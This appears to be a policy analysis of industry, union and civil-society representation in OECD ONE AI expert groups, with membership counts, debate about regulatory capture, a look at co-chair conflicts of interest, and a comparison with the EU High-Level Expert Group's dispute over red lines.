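The roster has 75 names. The first count below follows the OECD's labels, and the second groups the same people by where they worked.

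| | By OECD label | By employer |
|---|---|---|
| National delegations / national public bodies | 31 (41%) | 25 (33%) |
| European Commission | 6 (8%) | 6 (8%) |
| Other international organisations | 2 (3%) | 2 (3%) |
| Business | 13 (17%) | 13 (17%) |
| Technical / technical associations | 8 (11%) | 2 (3%) |
| Civil society and academia (a single label) | 15 (20%) | – |
| Universities and research institutes | – | 21 (28%) |
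| Civil society organisations | – | 4 (5%) |
| Independent experts | – | 2 (3%) |
| Trade unions | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 75 | 75 |

Business has 13 people in both columns, but one person differs. Clara Neppel has a business label but worked for IEEE, the engineers' association, so she moves out of the business count. Jack Clark has a technical label but counts here as an Anthropic employee, so he moves in, which adds the group's clearest link to a frontier lab.

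The 13 also include Nicole Primmer, who worked for BIAC. Without her there are 12 company employees, or 16%, the same share as in the first expert group. A stricter count would also drop Clark and Olivia Erdelyi, who was at both the company Soul Machines and a university, leaving ten, or 13%. Industry's share therefore changes little whether one counts by label or by employer.

The other labels are more misleading. Half of the eight "technical" members worked at universities or research institutes, including two at MIT. Of the 15 people under "civil society and academia", 11 were at universities, business schools or academic research centres. The other four were Suso Baleato of CSISAC, Nicolas Moës of The Future Society, Eva Thelisson of the AI Transparency Institute and Jibu Elias of INDIAai, an Indian AI portal that is a doubtful fit for the label. Business members outnumbered those from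 civil society organisations by more than three to one, although the labels make the two groups look roughly equal.

The group had no trade unionists. The only ones in the report, Victor Bernhardtz of the Swedish union Unionen and Nicolas Blanc of the French confederation CFE-CGC, took part in the public consultation by completing the survey. It is unclear whether TUAC turned down a place, couldn't find anyone or never received an invitation.

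The group paid some attention to labour issues, however. Two members came from the German labour ministry's policy lab, and the framework covers whether an AI system could displace workers. But a labour ministry also has to consider employers, so its staff are not a substitute for union members.

### Choosing what to count

Industry's share of the same group varies widely with the measure.

| Measure | Industry's share | What it shows | What it hides |
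|---|---|---|---|
| All seats | 13 of 75 (17%) | Presence in the whole group | Who attended and who spoke |
| Seats outside governments and international bodies | 13 of 36 (36%) | Balance among the other stakeholders | The officials' majority |
| Frontier labs only | 1 to 3 of 75 (1–4%) | Presence of the leading AI developers | Other companies with a stake |
| Co-chairs | 1 of 4 (25%) | Who could steer the discussion | Who else had influence |
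| Drafters from outside the OECD | 2 of 7 (29%) | Who worked on the text | Who wrote which passage |

A critic could fairly quote 36% and a defender 17%, so anyone citing a percentage should say what it is a percentage of. The second measure is better for judging whether companies outweigh unions and civil society, and the first is better for judging whether companies could outvote everyone else.

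The number of members from frontier labs depends on whether Microsoft counts as one. Clark is the only certain case, but Kuansan Wang worked for Microsoft Research and Igor Perisic for LinkedIn, which Microsoft owns. Counting only frontier labs would leave out members from IKEA, the bank Intesa Sanpaolo, Telefónica, Deloitte and the business data company Dun & Bradstreet. Those companies mostly use AI or advise on it, and their interests can differ from a developer's. For example, a bank that buys an AI system may want the supplier to be responsible for the system's faults.

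Chairs have more power than ordinary members, but each group has so few that one appointment can completely change industry's share of them, so it is better to look at several groups together. Five of the 19 known co-chairs across ONE AI (26%) worked for companies, which is higher than industry's share of seats in the classification group.

Influence on the text matters most and is hardest to measure. Two of the outside drafters, Clark and GitHub's Peter Cihon, worked for companies. Cihon is not on the roster, so a count of members would miss him. The OECD also named 26 other people whose contributions had significantly helped the framework. Five worked for companies and none for a civil society organisation. By these measures, industry contributed at least in proportion to its seats, while civil society contributed less than its seats would suggest.

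Counting by employer can also miss financial ties. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) found that a well-known article on AI policy had 17 authors, five of whom had company affiliations that the article did not disclose. A similar case comes from the OECD's work on competition, which is separate from ONE AI. *Corporate influence in competition policymaking* (2025), a blog post, quotes J. Kanter on an academic whose institute took money from large technology firms. In his account, the academic spoke at the OECD against a country's enforcement action without disclosing that they had signed a court brief opposing it. Anyone checking a group's balance should therefore ask academics about their funding as well as their employer.

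### The arguments over industry's role

Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, define regulatory capture as a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and results from industry influence. By that definition, a large industry share of seats does not by itself show capture, because a group with many company members could still give good advice. A group with very few could also give captured advice.

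#### Expertise and practicality

The main argument for including companies is that they know things governments don't. Wei and colleagues call some industry participation "both inevitable and desirable", especially where it gives regulators technical expertise. The classification roster partly supports this, since only three of the 13 people labelled as business had "policy" in their job title, and most of the others worked in data, engineering or general management.

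In *Business Perspectives on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Business at OECD (BIAC) asks for dialogue among all stakeholders to remain the basis of AI regulation, partly to avoid conflicting national rules. It also wants rules that are proportionate to risk and build on existing law. Companies therefore bring policy preferences as well as expertise, and the two can be hard to separate.

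For example, some of the framework's criteria, including the one on displacing workers, apply only "where objective and consistent information is available". The OECD explains that some information is hard to get early on or may be a trade secret. Company experts are well placed to say what information exists, but they also have a reason to say that disclosure would be difficult. There is no evidence that companies asked for this wording. Anyone who suspects they did would need to see the earlier drafts and the comments on them.

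#### Setting the agenda

The most common worry about industry is that it influences which problems a group discusses. Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts, and 15 of them described companies setting the agenda, for example by steering discussion away from some of the problems AI causes. The interviews were about US policy, so they suggest a plausible risk for the OECD but are not evidence that it happened there.

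Published criticism rarely names ONE AI. An exception is *Big Tech, International Organizations, and the Discursive Constitution of Global AI Governance*, a set of slides by McNeil, a doctoral researcher at McMaster University. McNeil lists expert groups, AI Futures and the OECD's blog among the channels through which large technology companies steer agendas, and argues that the resulting ideas favour innovation and flexible rules over binding law. But the slides do not identify any passage that a company had added to or removed from an OECD text, so they describe a possible route for influence without showing that anyone used it successfully.

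*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) gives a wider list of 27 ways companies can capture AI policy. One is direct involvement in making rules without a clear mandate. An ordinary seat in ONE AI probably doesn't qualify, because governments authorised the network. Another is governments adopting industry's framing of an issue, which could happen in any advisory group.

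Their study also shows how much such judgements vary. Two researchers independently read each of 100 news articles for signs of capture. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 articles and had none in common for 35, though they later settled the differences by discussion. A body assessing an expert group should therefore have at least two people judge it separately and then compare their conclusions.

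Defenders can reply that governments make the final decisions. By label, officials from governments and international bodies held 52% of the classification group's seats, and a committee of governments approved the report. This protects well against a company forcing through a text that governments dislike, but less well against agenda-setting, because delegates may never learn about an option that the group dropped early.

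#### Staff time

Companies also have more resources for taking part. According to Business at OECD's *Innovation and Technology*, BIAC's digital policy committee meets online twice a month, and its members attend OECD sessions, including those of expert groups. BIAC's experts can therefore arrive with a position they have already discussed with colleagues. Outside the OECD, SOMO's *Innovation or irrelevance* reports that Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent over €35 million in 2025 on influencing EU technology rules.

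*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) gives the usual explanation for this imbalance: an industry has more money and more reason to influence a law than members of the public, who each have only a small stake in it. The OECD can partly correct for this through invitations, although an invitation doesn't pay for the time needed to read drafts. For example, World Privacy Forum's *OECD.AI Expert Group on AI Futures* reports that the forum's director, Pam Dixon, joined that group by invitation.

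#### Missing unions and civil society

*AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work* (2025) calls for AI makers and other stakeholders to have an equal voice, so that corporate lobbying does not override workers' rights. The classification group fell far short of that standard. Trade unions want to take part in this work. TUAC welcomed the AI Principles in 2019 and said it had helped develop them with UNI Global Union. At a roundtable it held with BIAC, TUAC (2025) again argued that workers and unions must be actively involved.

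The public consultation made up for some of this. The OECD thanked four civil society groups for their feedback, including EPIC and Marc Rotenberg's current organisation, the Center for AI and Digital Policy. It also thanked five business associations, so industry gained another way to give its views. Wei and colleagues recommend giving people from outside industry more access at the early stages, but consultation comes after a group has chosen its approach.

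The complaint that the classification group lacked some stakeholders is stronger than the complaint that it had too many companies. Adding two trade unionists would have left industry's share at 17%, but it would have given workers representation in the group. Under its terms of reference, the OECD expects co-chairs to tell the Secretariat if they think a stakeholder group is underrepresented. A delegation worried about balance can ask the co-chairs whether they have done so.

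### Barry O'Brien's two roles

Barry O'Brien, a government and regulatory affairs executive at IBM, co-chaired the trustworthy AI group for two years and chairs Business at OECD's AI steering group, according to his OECD speaker page. He was also the nominee to represent business on GPAI's Steering Group for 2025.

On a favourable reading, O'Brien was a well-qualified chair whose interests were obvious. He had helped draft the AI Principles, and companies would have to apply much of what the group recommended. He also had two co-chairs, and the OECD's staff and member governments controlled the reports.

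A critic could say that O'Brien's job of representing IBM to governments was at odds with the impartiality expected of a chair, and that his fellow co-chairs did little to balance this. None of the three came from a government. Nozha Boujemaa also worked for a company, and Andrea Renda's think tank had Google, Facebook and Microsoft among its corporate members. Renda also held a university chair funded by Google until 2020, according to EUobserver's *How Big Tech dominates EU's AI ethics group* (2022). He said that Google had never interfered and that he did not take sides.

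The speaker page does not give the date O'Brien began chairing BIAC's steering group. If he took that post after leaving the trustworthy AI group, his conflict of interest as co-chair came mainly from his ties to IBM. If he held both posts at once, he could have helped form BIAC's position on a draft and then judged whether the OECD group had reached consensus on that draft.

Neither reading shows that O'Brien changed a report in IBM's favour. But the group could have foreseen the possible conflict and handled it simply, for instance by having another co-chair lead the discussion whenever IBM or BIAC had taken a position.

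IBM later had a co-chair in the AI Futures group as well, Francesca Rossi. OECD's *Expert Group on AI Futures Meeting 1 Summary* (2023) describes her as an IBM Fellow and the company's global leader on AI ethics. Her job is different in kind from O'Brien's, although both are counted the same way in a tally by employer. It is still reasonable to ask why one company supplied co-chairs to two groups.

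### The dispute over the EU's expert group

The European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI, which wrote ethics guidelines in 2018–19, had a much more open dispute about industry's share. Metzinger (2019), a philosopher and member of the group, counted 23 people from companies, 19 from academia and 10 from civil society among its 52 experts. He called the guidelines "strongly industry-dominated", though he thought them much better than anything China or the United States had. Klöver and Fanta, in *No red lines*, also counted lobby associations as industry, which brought its total to 26 members, or half the group.

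The Commission defended the choice on the grounds that the group's work went well beyond ethics and needed companies of different sizes and sectors (Breton, 2022, *Answer given by Mr Breton on behalf of the European Commission*). The membership had changed by then, but 23 of the final 50 members still came from industry, compared with six from civil society.

The most serious complaint was about the text of the guidelines. The group had asked Metzinger and Urs Bergmann of the retailer Zalando to define "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow. They proposed several, including scoring citizens and identifying people automatically by their faces. Metzinger told EUobserver that industry representatives threatened to leave if the document called anything "non-negotiable". The group's chair, a former Nokia executive, told him to take the term out, and the final version has no red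 lines.

Two academics also used this tactic. Klöver and Fanta report that Virginia Dignum and Luciano Floridi threatened to withdraw over a section on long-term risks, and that the group reduced the section to a footnote.

The EU group's numbers don't apply well to ONE AI. Industry had half of the EU group. In the OECD's classification group, officials had a majority, and industry had 36% of the seats outside governments and international bodies. The EU experts also wrote their own guidelines, whereas OECD staff write most of ONE AI's reports and governments approve them. A company that threatened to leave an OECD group would therefore have less power over the result, although the Secretariat might still soften a text to keep everyone involved.

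Some people served in both the EU group and the OECD network. Boujemaa and Barry O'Sullivan chaired the EU group's two working groups, according to Metzinger, and both were later on the classification roster. Renda was also in the EU group. FE News' *Université Paris-Saclay to advise EU on #AI strategy* reported that Boujemaa joined the EU group from a university institute. She later moved to IKEA.

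Outsiders learned about the missing red lines because Metzinger and others spoke to journalists. Counting members or reading the final guidelines would not have revealed them. ONE AI's confidentiality rules make such disclosures less likely, so the lack of a similar scandal is only weak evidence that nothing similar has happened. A government or stakeholder body with someone in a group has a better way to look for influence: it can ask the Secretariat for successive drafts and check what disappeared between them.
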